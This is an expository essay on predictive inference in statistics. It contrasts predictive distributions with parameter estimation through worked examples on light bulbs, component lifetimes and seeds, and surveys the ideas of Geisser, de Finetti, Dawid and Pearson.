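# Predictive distributions versus parametric inference: the argument that statistics should predict observables

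## Parameters, observables and predictive distributions

Statistical inference uses data to draw conclusions about something the data do not show directly. Most textbooks and published analyses draw conclusions about parameters, the unknown constants in a mathematical model of the data, such as a population mean, a failure rate or the average effect of a drug. Predictive inference instead draws conclusions about observables, quantities that somebody has observed or could in principle observe, such as the next patient's blood pressure. Its main tool in Bayesian statistics is the predictive distribution, a probability distribution for observations not yet made, given those already made. Laplace derived such a distribution in a memoir of 1774 (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020, *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*).

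Some statisticians go further and hold that inference should concern observables throughout, with parameters as tools at most. This view is called predictivism, and its best-known advocates in the twentieth century were the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Seymour Geisser. The debate continues, and *Statistical Science*, a leading review journal, published its *Special Issue on Contemporary Bayesian Prediction* in February 2025.

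### One sample, two questions

Suppose an engineer takes 100 light bulbs off a production line and burns them until they fail. They last 1,000 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 100 hours. (The standard deviation measures scatter. In a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean.) The factory manager wants to know the long-run average life of bulbs from this line. A customer wants to know how long the next bulb off the line will burn.

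The average lifetime of 100 bulbs varies much less from batch to batch than the lifetimes of single bulbs do. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of single bulbs divided by the square root of the number of bulbs, here 100/√100, or 10 hours. So the manager can put the long-run mean between about 980 and 1,020 hours. The customer has to allow for the variation among single bulbs and can say only that the next one will probably last between 800 and 1,200 hours, an interval ten times as wide from the same data.

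The 100 recorded lifetimes are the sample. To get from them to either answer, the engineer needs a statistical model, which is a family of probability distributions that might have produced the sample, one for each value of the parameter. In one such model, lifetimes are independent and normally distributed with unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 100 hours, treated as known to keep the arithmetic short. The parameter is θ, and nobody can observe it. Burning ten thousand more bulbs would give the engineer a better estimate of θ, but still an estimate, because θ describes an endless production run. The life of the next bulb is also unknown now, but the customer will observe it in about six weeks.

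### Intervals for the mean

A confidence interval is computed from a sample by a rule, such as "sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors". This rule yields an interval that contains θ in 95% of repeated samples, whatever θ is, and that share is the rule's coverage. Once the engineer has computed 980 to 1,020, θ either lies in that range or does not. Frequentist theory takes probability to be long-run frequency, so it attaches no probability to that particular interval. Morey and colleagues, in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the name Fundamental Confidence Fallacy for the belief that the computed interval has a 95% probability of containing θ. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, thinks almost every user of statistics commits it.

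Bayesians use probability to measure somebody's uncertainty, so they can give θ itself a distribution. The prior distribution p(θ) expresses what the engineer thinks about θ before the test. The posterior distribution p(θ | data) expresses what she should think afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects them:

p(θ | data) = f(data | θ) p(θ) / ∫ f(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here f(data | θ) is the model's probability density for the recorded lifetimes if the mean is θ, and the denominator only makes the total probability equal to one. An interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% credible interval. It is correct to read this interval in the natural way, as having a 95% probability of containing θ, given the model and the prior.

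A 95% confidence interval can nearly coincide with a 95% credible interval. Stephens repeats an argument that Leonard Savage illustrated with the weighing of a potato. The two intervals are very nearly the same if the prior is nearly flat for five standard errors on either side of the measurement and never enormously higher elsewhere. For the bulbs, the prior would have to be nearly flat between 950 and 1,050 hours, and the posterior would then be approximately normal with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 10. If years of records had instead led the engineer to a normal prior with mean 1,040 and standard deviation 10, the posterior mean would be 1,020 and the credible interval would run from about 1,006 to 1,034. The confidence interval would not change, because it doesn't use the records.

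### From the posterior to the next bulb

Neither interval is about the customer's bulb. Write y for its life. If the engineer knew θ, the model would supply the distribution of y, namely f(y | θ). She has only a posterior for θ, so she averages:

f(y | data) = ∫ f(y | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

This is the predictive distribution. The left side contains no θ; it is a distribution for the next lifetime given the lifetimes on record, together with the model and the prior. On the right, f(y | θ) is the scatter of single bulbs around a given mean, and p(θ | data) is the weight that the posterior gives to that mean. The integral adds up the products over every possible mean. (In this form the formula assumes that the old bulbs carry no information about the new one beyond what they reveal about θ. Where they do carry more, as in a time series, f(y | θ, data) replaces f(y | θ).)

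Simulation can approximate the same average. *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter in the manual for the Bayesian software Stan, describes how to draw a mean from the posterior, say 1,007 hours, and then draw a lifetime from the model with that mean, say 912 hours. After many thousands of repetitions, the simulated lifetimes approximate the predictive distribution, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them is a 95% prediction interval for the next bulb.

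The integral has an exact solution for the bulbs. With the flat prior, the predictive distribution is normal with mean 1,000 and variance 100² + 10² = 10,100, so the standard deviation is 100.5 hours and the 95% interval runs from 803 to 1,197. The first term of the variance is the scatter of bulbs around their mean, and the second is the engineer's uncertainty about the mean. The Stan manual calls these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

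A quicker and common method is to put the estimate of θ into the model. The result, f(y | θ = 1,000), is called the plug-in or estimative distribution. It is normal with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 100, so the engineer who uses it treats the mean as known exactly. This matters after four bulbs but hardly matters after 100, when the interval is an hour too short at each end.

Coverage measures the error. It is the share of repetitions, each with a new sample and a new bulb, in which a prediction interval contains the future observation. Tian and colleagues call a method exact if its coverage equals the nominal level, the one the user asked for, at every value of the parameter. The predictive interval is exact in the bulb model because the gap between the next lifetime and the mean lifetime of the n bulbs tested has variance 100² + 100²/n whatever θ is. The plug-in interval has coverage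 below the nominal level, as the table shows. Widths are in hours, for 95% intervals with the standard deviation known; in small samples, not knowing the standard deviation would widen them further.

| Bulbs tested | Interval for the mean | Predictive interval for the next bulb | Coverage of the plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ± 98 | ± 219 | 92.0% |
| 20 | ± 44 | ± 201 | 94.4% |
| 100 | ± 20 | ± 197 | 94.9% |
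| 10,000 | ± 2 | ± 196 | 95.0% |

The shortfall in plug-in coverage with 100 bulbs is about a fifth of the shortfall with 20. This agrees with the general result, cited by Tian and colleagues, that under regularity conditions the error in plug-in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The second and third columns show that, as the sample grows, the interval for the mean shrinks towards zero, while the interval for the next bulb stops shrinking at 196 hours. More data reduces only the uncertainty about the parameter. To narrow the interval for a single bulb further, the engineer would need a different model, perhaps one that uses the thickness of each filament.

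The customer's interval also depends more on the shape of the model. Suppose the line produces two sorts of bulb, half of them failing close to 900 hours and half close to 1,100. The mean is still 1,000, the standard deviation is still about 100, and the manager's interval is still good, because averages of many independent lifetimes are nearly normal either way. But the normal predictive distribution peaks at 1,000 hours, where almost no bulb fails. More data will not correct this mismatch while the engineer keeps the normal model, although a quick look at the lifetimes would reveal it.

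Besides interval coverage, another way to judge a forecast is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true density of the next observation and the density the forecaster gave it. It is zero when the two distributions agree. For the bulb model, the divergence averaged over repeated samples is 1/(2n) for the plug-in distribution and ½ ln(1 + 1/n) for the predictive distribution with a flat prior. The predictive distribution has the smaller divergence at every sample size and for every θ: 0.35 against 0.50 after one bulb, though only 0.00498 against 0.00500 after a hundred. John Aitchison proved this result for a normal mean in 1975, as *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) recounts. The same paper adds that the flat prior is not the best choice for predicting three or more normal quantities with separate means at once. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian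 Prediction* (Clarke and Yao, 2023) explains Aitchison's result more generally by showing that, of all possible distributions for the next observation, the predictive distribution has the smallest divergence on average over the posterior.

That average depends on accepting the posterior, which not everyone does. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doesn't believe the usual story about priors, points out in *Predictive Distributions in Statistics* (2026) that plug-in distributions also converge on the truth when the estimator does. He doubts whether the extra spread of the Bayesian distribution gets anything right before they converge. For the normal mean with a flat prior it does, since the extra spread brings coverage up to 95%. The doubt has more force where an informative prior or a complicated model sets the size of the spread, because nothing then guarantees the coverage.

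### What readers make of the two intervals

Published results usually show a confidence interval for a mean, and readers often mistake it for the wider interval that predicts single observations. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, told some 2,400 online participants that they were competing to slide a boulder across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, against 100 for the standard one, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two means, computed from 1,000 slides, which extended about a metre either way. Others saw 95% prediction intervals for single slides, which extended about 30 metres either way. The special boulder wins about 57% of the time. Participants who saw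 the confidence intervals were willing to pay more for it and overestimated its chance of winning by more than those who saw the prediction intervals.

Experts can also significantly overestimate the effect of a treatment when they see only the uncertainty about the mean. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three experiments that found this among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants judged the effect more accurately when the chart also showed the variability of individual outcomes. The experiments make a good case for reporting the wider interval for individual outcomes, but they leave open whether to report the narrower interval for the mean as well.

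### Goal or intermediate step

In 1965 Harry Roberts, a statistician at the University of Chicago, remarked that the posterior distribution of the parameters was usually the main objective of a Bayesian analysis, and that Bayesians had paid relatively little attention to the predictive distributions that every prior and posterior implies. Bayesians had used these distributions mainly to design studies, for instance to choose a sample size. Roberts tentatively suggested ways to use them in inference itself, to select, interpret and validate models.

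Later predictivists made a stronger claim. Dennis Lindley, who led the Bayesian revival in Britain, used to say that statisticians should concentrate "not on Greek letters but on the Roman letters", meaning the observable xs and ys and not the θs. His former student Philip Dawid repeated the phrase in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), adding that there is little point in inferring an unknown mean when "we'll never know if we got it right or wrong". A forecast about the next bulb, by contrast, can be proved wrong within weeks. Clarke and Yao make a similar distinction. In what they call the estimation view, the estimated quantity is well defined and important apart from any use in prediction, whereas in the predictive view an estimator is only as good as the predictions it helps to produce. They consider the predictive view more fundamental because good prediction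 does not directly require a good model.

A predictivist can still use θ. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) describes the position as starting from a probability distribution over the observations and introducing a parameter if that is mathematically convenient. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, likewise treat parameters as an intermediate step between past and future observations, but they add that inference about parameters remains a core problem of statistics.

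Predictivists can account even for the factory manager, who asked about the long-run mean. They would say that she wanted a forecast about a large batch, and that the parameter was a convenient stand-in for it. If she is about to ship 10,000 bulbs, their average life is an observable, and its 95% prediction interval is 1,000 ± 19.7 hours, almost the same as the interval for θ.

It is much harder to settle whether every parameter is a stand-in of this kind. Dawid distinguishes extrinsic parameters, such as the speed of light, which have a meaning outside any one model, from intrinsic ones, such as a variance, which only describe a distribution. Many statisticians would call the bias of a coin a real property of the coin, but Dawid, following de Finetti, takes it to be part of the model.

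## Geisser's proposal of 1971 and 1975: infer what can be observed

Seymour Geisser came to prediction through classification. Around 1960, at the US National Institutes of Health, he worked on assigning an individual to one of two groups from several measurements. The usual method, due to R. A. Fisher, separates the groups with a line and puts everyone on the same side of it into the same group. A Bayesian calculation instead gives each individual a probability of belonging to each group. In *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser* (Christensen and Johnson, 2007), Geisser said that this finer distinction won him over to Bayesian methods, which led him to think about observables instead of "the parameters that you never see". A person's group counts as an observable even when it is already determined but unknown to the statistician. Geisser called such an inference retrodiction, but the statistician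 David Cox refused to let him use the word in a paper.

Geisser set out the general view at a conference in Waterloo, Ontario, in 1970. His paper, *The inferential use of predictive distributions*, came out in 1971 and included a catalogue of ordinary estimation and testing problems recast as predictions. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975), he argued more bluntly that the emphasis of statistical inference "has been misplaced". The first two pages make four arguments without separating them, and someone who believes parameters are real could accept some of them more easily than others.

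### Parameters that exist only in a model

The argument about existence starts with a common kind of consultation. An experimenter brings data and a loosely worded question. The statistician picks a convenient model, rewords the question as one about the model's parameter, and gives a precise answer about what Geisser calls an artificial construct. For example, the exponential distribution, a common model for lifetimes, assumes that an item's risk of failing in the next hour is the same however old it is. Its only parameter is this constant failure rate. If the items wear out, there is no constant failure rate for an interval to contain, but the next item still has a lifetime.

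A defender of parameters can reply that the estimated rate still corresponds to one divided by the mean life, and that the mean life is a fact about the factory. Geisser came close to accepting this. Two months before his death in 2004, he told Christensen and Johnson that parameters are "artifacts of our minds", and real only when they are the limit of some statistic as the number of observations goes to infinity. On that view, the factory manager's long-run mean again stands in for the average life of a very large batch.

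The 1975 report also uses the word "parameter" narrowly, for components of a model that nobody could observe even in principle. The speed of light is then not a parameter, because physicists can measure it, though with some error. The total of a finite population in a sample survey is not one either, because the people left out of the sample have answers too. This definition avoids the most obvious counterexamples but leaves the boundary unclear. If the speed of light is potentially observable because it can be measured with error, the same reasoning seems to apply to the average effect of a drug, which clinical trials also measure with error. One possible answer, using Dawid's distinction, is that the speed of light has a meaning outside any one model, but the drug's average effect in a stated group of patients arguably does too. So this argument rests entirely on a view of what exists,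 and it persuades only people who already regard the parameter in question as a fiction.

Recent predictivists make a less philosophical version of the argument. Clarke and Rigo (2025) argue that the processes behind much modern data are so complex, relative to the information in the data, that any model is likely to be badly wrong, and that there may be nothing stable enough to estimate. This argument holds even if parameters are real, as long as they cannot be estimated. But instability is also a problem for prediction, which needs something to stay the same between the old observations and the new ones.

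### A client who keeps some of the data back

Geisser's second complaint is that observation can almost never expose a bad estimate of a parameter, which he suggests has helped applied statisticians keep their high reputation. Further observations may contradict a prediction, however, or a "sly client" may hold back a random portion of the data and use it to privately judge both the predictions and perhaps the statistician. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that statisticians should put their heads "above the parapet" and make statements that others can test.

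This argument holds even if parameters are real, because nobody can observe the mean life of the bulbs. But it needs two qualifications.

A single outcome rarely refutes a probability. Geisser told Christensen and Johnson that a predicted event will either happen or not, so you know where you stand. That is true of a prediction, made without a probability, that the next bulb will fail before 1,200 hours. But if the engineer says the bulb has a 95% probability of lasting between 803 and 1,197 hours, and it lasts 1,250, that bulb may be one of the 5% expected to fall outside the range. To check the engineer's figure, the client would have to keep back a hundred bulbs and count the misses. About five misses would be consistent with it, and fifteen would be strong evidence against it.

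Parametric statements are also more open to refutation than Geisser suggests. If the engineer puts the mean between 980 and 1,020 hours, and the next 10,000 bulbs average 1,060, nobody will go on defending her interval. A predictivist can fairly answer that the interval could be refuted only because it implied a prediction about a large batch. But then the two kinds of statement differ in how directly they can be tested. The forecast for a single bulb can be checked within weeks, while checking the interval for the mean takes a much larger study that usually nobody runs.

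### The question the client asked

Geisser also thinks that parametric inference often doesn't answer the question being asked. He blames textbook exercises that begin by supposing an interest in some parametric function, which he writes as BLAH(θ). He thinks years of these exercises have taught statisticians to interpret every question as one about parameters. The textbook chapter *Why Prediction?* gives a medical example. A statistician may estimate the probability that a cancer will recur and attach a standard error, but a forecast of when it will recur, with a margin for error, is easier to understand and closer to what the patient and physician want to know.

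Geisser gives no data for his empirical claim that clients mostly want inferences about observables. The claim is plausible for patients and for the customer with one light bulb, but less so for a physicist or for a health ministry choosing a treatment for a whole country. It doesn't depend on whether parameters exist, since a client may have no use for a parameter even if it is real.

### Tests turned into predictions

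The 1971 catalogue supports the most practical claim, that statisticians could usefully restate most estimation and testing problems as problems of prediction. Suppose a factory burns 10,000 bulbs from each of two production lines, and line B's bulbs last 20 hours longer on average, with a standard deviation of 100 hours on each line. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 hours, so a test overwhelmingly rejects the hypothesis that the means are equal. The predictive question is how likely the next bulb from line B is to outlast the next one from line A, and the answer is only 56%. In 1971 Geisser and his former student Peter Enis published a paper on estimating this kind of probability.

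A buyer of one bulb needs to know the 56%, which the test does not provide. For a wholesaler who will buy 10,000 bulbs from one line or the other, the predicted difference between the average lives of two such batches is 20 hours, give or take 4. The ordinary confidence interval for the difference between the parameters is 20 hours, give or take 3, so recasting the question as a prediction changes little here except the wording. Such recasting is nearly always possible, but it adds information mainly when the future cases are few or when the variation among them matters to the decision. Someone who believes that parameters are real can accept all of this.

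*Why Prediction?* extends the claim to most of the rest of statistics. For example, to ask whether two variables are associated is to ask whether predictions that treat them as independent do noticeably worse than predictions that don't. The chapter also answers the old objection that one can predict a phenomenon well without understanding it. It argues that a model brings understanding only after extensive validation, which consists mainly of successful predictions. Ronald Christensen made the same point to Geisser in 2004 and credited him with the idea, and Geisser replied that Christensen had expressed it better. Successful predictions are evidence for a model, but this doesn't show that prediction is the aim. A geneticist may test a theory of inheritance by predicting the coats of the next litter of mice while being interested only in the genes.

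### De Finetti's reason: a bet that somebody can settle

Bruno de Finetti had a different reason for restricting inference to observables, based on the meaning of probability. For him a probability is a person's degree of belief, and betting gives it a definite value. In Vovk's presentation, a forecaster's probability of rain tomorrow is the price at which he would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 euro if it rains and nothing otherwise.

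To avoid a sure loss, the forecaster must then set prices that obey the rules of probability. Suppose he prices the ticket on rain at 0.60 euros and a second ticket, which pays if it stays dry, at 0.60 as well. An opponent sells him both for 1.20, pays out 1 euro on whichever ticket wins, and keeps 0.20 whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti called prices coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

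De Finetti's argument requires bets that can be settled. A bet on rain tomorrow can be settled tomorrow evening, but a bet that the mean life θ lies between 980 and 1,020 hours can never be settled, because no observation will reveal θ. The price a forecaster sets for the bet on θ therefore commits the forecaster to nothing. This is why, on de Finetti's account, a forecaster's beliefs are primarily prices for bets on sequences of observations.

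The predictive approach can still use parameters as a convenience. Suppose that a forecaster prices bets on sequences of coin tosses so that only the number of heads matters, not their order, and would do the same for sequences of any length. The tosses are then exchangeable, and de Finetti proved that the prices are exactly those of somebody who believes that the coin has a fixed, unknown chance of heads and has a prior distribution for it. The forecaster need not believe in any such chance and can treat it as a way of writing down the bets. Geisser (1984), in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials*, likewise treats the parametric model for trials with two outcomes as a special or limiting case of the predictive one.

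The betting argument assumes that probability is a willingness to bet, not that parameters are fictions. The mean life might be real, and a bet on it could still never be settled. Frequentists reject the assumption, and many Bayesians would say that a degree of belief can make sense even when no bet on it can be settled. Coherence is also a weak demand. A forecaster in a desert who gives rain a probability of 0.99 every day, and no rain 0.01, is coherent. Vovk proves a stronger result about forecasts that a Bayesian revises from day to day. Whatever the sequence of forecasts, an opponent who bets against them cannot gain without risking a loss. So a forecaster can satisfy de Finetti's requirement and still be badly wrong, and only the outcomes can show it.

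### An attitude that several methods can serve

Geisser was a Bayesian, but he describes predictivism as an attitude that several modes of inference can put into practice, not only Bayesian ones. The attitude is that inferences should be limited to potentially observable things "unless compelling reasons to contrary exist". He sorts these modes by how much the statistician has to assume.

A high-structure analysis has both a model for the observations and a prior distribution for its parameters. It yields the full predictive distribution, which Geisser calls the ultimate in statistical prediction, with everything else a summary of it. He also classes Fisher's fiducial method as high-structure, although it derives a distribution for the parameter without a prior. Geisser notes that many statisticians doubt whether the fiducial method is valid.

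An intermediate-structure analysis keeps the model and drops the prior. It can produce a frequentist prediction interval, which Geisser thought a dead end because it attaches no probability to the next observation once the data are known. It can also produce a predictive likelihood, which David Hinkley and Steffen Lauritzen had just proposed independently of each other. Suppose 3 of 10 trials have succeeded and we want to predict how many of the next 10 will. For each possible answer t, the statistician imagines the 3 + t successes scattered at random over all 20 trials and computes the chance that exactly 3 of them land in the first 10. This chance does not depend on the unknown success rate. It is 0.37 for t = 3, 0.35 for t = 2, 0.33 for t = 4 and 0.11 for t = 0. These figures rank the possible answers by plausibility, but they are not probabilities of those answers and do not add up to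 one.

A low-structure analysis drops even the model. The statistician chooses a prediction formula with an adjustable number and sets that number to the value with which the formula best predicts parts of the existing data from the rest, a procedure now known as cross-validation. Geisser insists that the number is only a convenient part of the formula, not a "platonic ideal" with a true value.

### Lifetimes, with a prior from guesses about lifetimes

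The 1975 report ends with an example that goes through the Bayesian version in detail. Let the lives of some component, in months say, follow an exponential distribution with failure rate μ:

f(x | μ) = μ e^(−μx)

For the prior Geisser takes a gamma distribution, in which p(μ) is proportional to μ^(δ−1) e^(−γμ). It has a shape δ and a scale γ, and somebody has to choose them. Few engineers have an opinion about the distribution of a failure rate, but many could say roughly how long such components last and how much they vary. So Geisser averages the model over the prior and obtains the distribution of a single life before any data:

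f(x) = δ γ^δ / (γ + x)^(δ+1)

This distribution has mean g = γ/(δ − 1) and variance V = g² δ/(δ − 2). The engineer guesses g and V, which both describe lifetimes, and solving the equations gives δ = 2V/(V − g²) and γ = g(δ − 1). If she guesses a mean of 10 months and a variance of 300 (a standard deviation of about 17 months), then δ = 3 and γ = 20.

The formula for δ works only if V is greater than g². An engineer who expects a mean life of 10 months and a standard deviation of 5 will find no prior that fits, because no mixture of exponential distributions varies so little relative to its mean. By guessing at observables, she learns that the model is bad before she collects any data, which she would not have learned by guessing directly at the distribution of μ.

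Geisser finds it even more natural to start from two distributions of lives, f(x | μ) and f(x), and to deduce the prior p(μ) from them, where f(x) describes the lives the engineer expects to see. This is possible here because f(x) is the integral of μ e^(−μx) p(μ) over μ, which is the Laplace transform of μ p(μ), and only one prior can produce a given transform.

Now suppose that five components fail after 12 months on average, 60 months in all. The posterior distribution is again a gamma, with shape 3 + 5 = 8 and scale 20 + 60 = 80, and averaging the model over it gives the predictive distribution for the next life:

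f(x | data) = 8 × 80⁸ / (80 + x)⁹

The predictive mean is 80/7, or about 11.4 months, an average of the observed 12 and the guessed 10 with weights 5/7 and 2/7. The chance that the next component lasts longer than x months is (80/(80 + x))⁸. For 40 months this is (80/120)⁸, or about 0.039.

The plug-in calculation instead uses a single estimate of the failure rate. The posterior mean is 8/80, or 0.1 a month, and an exponential distribution with that rate gives a probability of e⁻⁴, or 0.018, that a life exceeds 40 months. This is less than half the predictive probability of 0.039. The posterior allows for rates well below and well above 0.1, and the lower rates raise the probability more than the higher ones reduce it. At a rate of 0.05 the probability is 0.135, and at 0.15 it is 0.002. The plug-in answer also depends on which parameter the statistician estimates. If she estimates the mean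 life instead of the rate, the same posterior gives 80/7 months, and plugging this in gives a probability of 0.030, while the predictive probability stays the same.

The gap comes from the small sample. With 500 lives averaging 12 months and the same prior, the predictive probability is 0.0358 and the plug-in probability is 0.0354. Both depend on the exponential model, as does everything in the example about long lives, because all five components may have failed well before 40 months.

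Geisser also considers an engineer who will guess the mean but not the variance. He chooses the weights that would have best predicted each life from the other four and the guess. Under the resulting rule, the engineer keeps the guess whenever the sample mean lies within one standard error of it. With a guess of 10 and an average of 12 from five lives, the engineer still predicts 10 unless the standard deviation of the five is below about 4.5 months, which would be unusual for exponential lives with a mean near 12.

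### What became of the proposal

One of the Waterloo paper's four discussants, the British statistician I. J. Good, said he had heard of a paper in which de Finetti also argued for inference about observables. English-speaking statisticians knew little of de Finetti until a translation of his *Theory of Probability* came out in 1974 and 1975. Geisser recalled to Christensen and Johnson that interest in his own paper "seemed to be passive" because people cared only about parametric inference.

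Aitchison and Dunsmore's 1975 textbook, *Statistical Prediction Analysis*, was the first book-length treatment of the subject. Its *Introduction* describes prediction in terms of an informative experiment e, already performed, and a future experiment f, about which the statistician wants to make a reasoned statement. The first can inform the second only if they are linked. For the light bulbs, e is the test of 100 bulbs, f is the burning of the next one, and the link is the mean θ that they share, so the analysis uses the parameter even if it never reports it. Geisser welcomed the work in a 1976 *Book Review* as "the first to address itself to predictivism".

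Dennis Lindley, who wanted statisticians to think about observables rather than parameters, invited de Finetti to give a series of lectures at University College London. The lectures strongly impressed Philip Dawid, then a young member of the department. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that Geisser, Aitchison and Dunsmore had emphasised prediction, but that he went further and thought it was all a statistician should be doing.

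Dawid's own approach grew out of twice-yearly meetings between statisticians and eminent physicians at the Royal College of Physicians, where the discussion turned at one point to how to judge probability forecasts. Meteorologists had already worked on this problem. One of their criteria is calibration, which means that it should rain on about 30% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Dawid studied calibration in a 1982 paper, and in 1984 he proposed the prequential approach, a name made from "predictive" and "sequential". As *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) relates, he recommended that statisticians specify a distribution for the next observation at each step, given those so far. In the lifetime example, the engineer would announce a distribution for the first life, with a median of 5.2 months, see how long the component lasted, announce a distribution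 for the second, and so on. After the five lives, her median for the sixth would be 7.2 months. An assessor then judges the model by comparing each forecast with its outcome.

The assessor considers only the forecasts the engineer issued and what then happened. Frequentist assessment also depends on how a method would have performed in other samples that nobody drew, and Dawid regards these imaginary repetitions as "excess baggage". Without them, it is possible to assess forecasters who don't follow a fixed formula. A weather service, for example, revises tomorrow's forecast using reports from all over the world that no simple model includes, yet anyone can compare its forecasts with the weather that followed.

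Vovk uses betting to test forecasts against reality, which coherence does not do. A sceptic starts with 1 euro and buys tickets at the forecaster's prices, but may never let his capital fall below zero. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.2 on each of ten days, and the sceptic thinks 0.5 is more accurate. Each morning he can spend his whole capital on tickets that will multiply it by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it rains and by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if it doesn't. He ends with (2.5 × 0.625)⁵, or about 9.3 euros, if it rains on five of the ten days, and with about 15 cents if it rains on two. The larger his final capital, the stronger the evidence against the forecasts, and the calculation involves no parameter.

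In the same conversation with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid called the prequential principle rather vague and doubted that it affected what anybody did, apart from his two interviewers and perhaps a few others. Geisser was more hopeful about predictivism in general. Some thirty years after the Waterloo conference, he wrote that interest in observables was "continuing to gain ground". Within biostatistics, he expected prediction to become more important mainly in deciding whether to continue a clinical trial and which of several treatments best suits a particular patient.

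## Pearson's problem of 1920: from past trials to the next ones

In 1920, fifty years before Geisser's Waterloo paper, the English statistician Karl Pearson published "The Fundamental Problem of Practical Statistics." The problem is entirely about observables. An event has occurred r times in N trials, and we have no prior knowledge of how often it occurs in general. What is the probability that it will occur t times in M further trials? For example, a gardener sows ten seeds from a large sack and seven sprout. She wants to know how many of the next five will sprout.

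Hinkley (1976), in *On Predictive Inference*, writes that Pearson wanted to re-examine how generally Thomas Bayes's eighteenth-century solution applied, and that statisticians then largely ignored the question for decades while they worked on parametric inference. Because each outcome is only a yes or a no, it is easy to see in this problem how a parameter enters a prediction and whether it has to.

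### Bayes, Laplace and the sunrise

Bayes was a clergyman whose essay on the subject came out in 1764, after his death, through his friend Richard Price. He supposed that the event had a fixed but unknown chance θ, and that before the trials every value of θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Statisticians now call this a uniform prior. Laplace made the same assumption in 1774, apparently without knowing of the essay. For a single further trial it gives a probability of success of

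(r + 1) / (N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the gardener's next seed has a probability of 8/12, or 0.667, of sprouting.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989) defends this much-ridiculed calculation in *The Rule of Succession*. The example was already common in arguments about David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Laplace's figure is for a person who knows only the record of past sunrises, and he added at once that the odds are incomparably greater for somebody who understands what governs the days and seasons.

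A more serious objection concerns long runs. If all N trials so far have succeeded, the uniform prior gives probability (N + 1)/(N + M + 1) that the next M will all succeed. Zabell calculated that the sun would then have only a 56% chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years. The probability that it will rise for ever is zero, because the uniform prior gives no probability to the exact value θ = 1. In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys avoided this by putting some prior probability on the end points. If someone gives half the prior probability to θ = 1 and spreads the other half evenly, ten successes in a row raise the probability that there will never be a failure to 11/12.

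By the time Pearson wrote, the dispute was mainly about the uniform prior. Fisher (1922), in *Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, used Pearson's paper as his chief illustration of how neglected the subject's foundations were, complaining that it purported to prove Bayes's assumption. Pearson's son Egon later tried to test by experiment whether the chances of events in general are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fisher conceded in *Bayes' Theorem and the Fourfold Table* that the assumption would matter a great deal if anybody could justify it. In *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability* (1989), Zabell concludes that Bayesian methods remained theoretically respectable until the 1920s, when first Fisher and then Jerzy Neyman eclipsed them for about 25 years.

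### Five more seeds

For five seeds instead of one, the calculation has the same form as the one for the light bulbs. If the gardener knew θ, the probability that t of the next M seeds sprout would be the binomial probability C(M,t) θ^t (1 − θ)^(M−t), where C(M,t) is the number of ways to choose t seeds out of M. She doesn't know θ, but Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives it the posterior density

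p(θ | r) = [(N + 1)! / (r! (N − r)!)] θ^r (1 − θ)^(N−r)

She multiplies the two and integrates over θ. The only integral she needs is that of θ^a (1 − θ)^b from 0 to 1, which equals a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. After some cancelling, the result is

P(t | r) = C(r + t, r) × C(N − r + M − t, N − r) / C(N + M + 1, M)

This is a beta-binomial distribution, and θ has disappeared from it. For no seeds sprouting out of five, it gives 1 × 56/4,368, or 0.0128. Laplace's rule gives the same figure one seed at a time. The first seed fails with probability 4/12. If it does, the record becomes 7 sprouted out of 11, so the second fails with probability 5/13, and so on:

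4/12 × 5/13 × 6/14 × 7/15 × 8/16 = 0.0128

The plug-in calculation multiplies 0.3 by itself five times, without learning anything from each failure.

| Seeds sprouting out of 5 | Predictive, uniform prior | Plug-in, θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0128 | 0.0024 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.302 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.181 | 0.168 |

The predictive probability of total failure is about five times the plug-in probability, for the same reason as with the long lifetimes in Geisser's example. Seven sprouting out of ten has probability 0.27 when θ is 0.7 and still has probability 0.12 when θ is 0.5. Five failures in a row are about thirteen times as likely when θ is 0.5 as when it is 0.7.

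At the other end of the table, the two columns nearly agree only because two effects almost cancel. The uniform prior lowers the expected share from 0.7 to 0.667, which makes five successes less likely, and the uncertainty about θ makes them more likely. If the gardener plugged in 0.667 instead of 0.7, five successes would have probability 0.132 and no successes 0.0041.

### What the prior contributes

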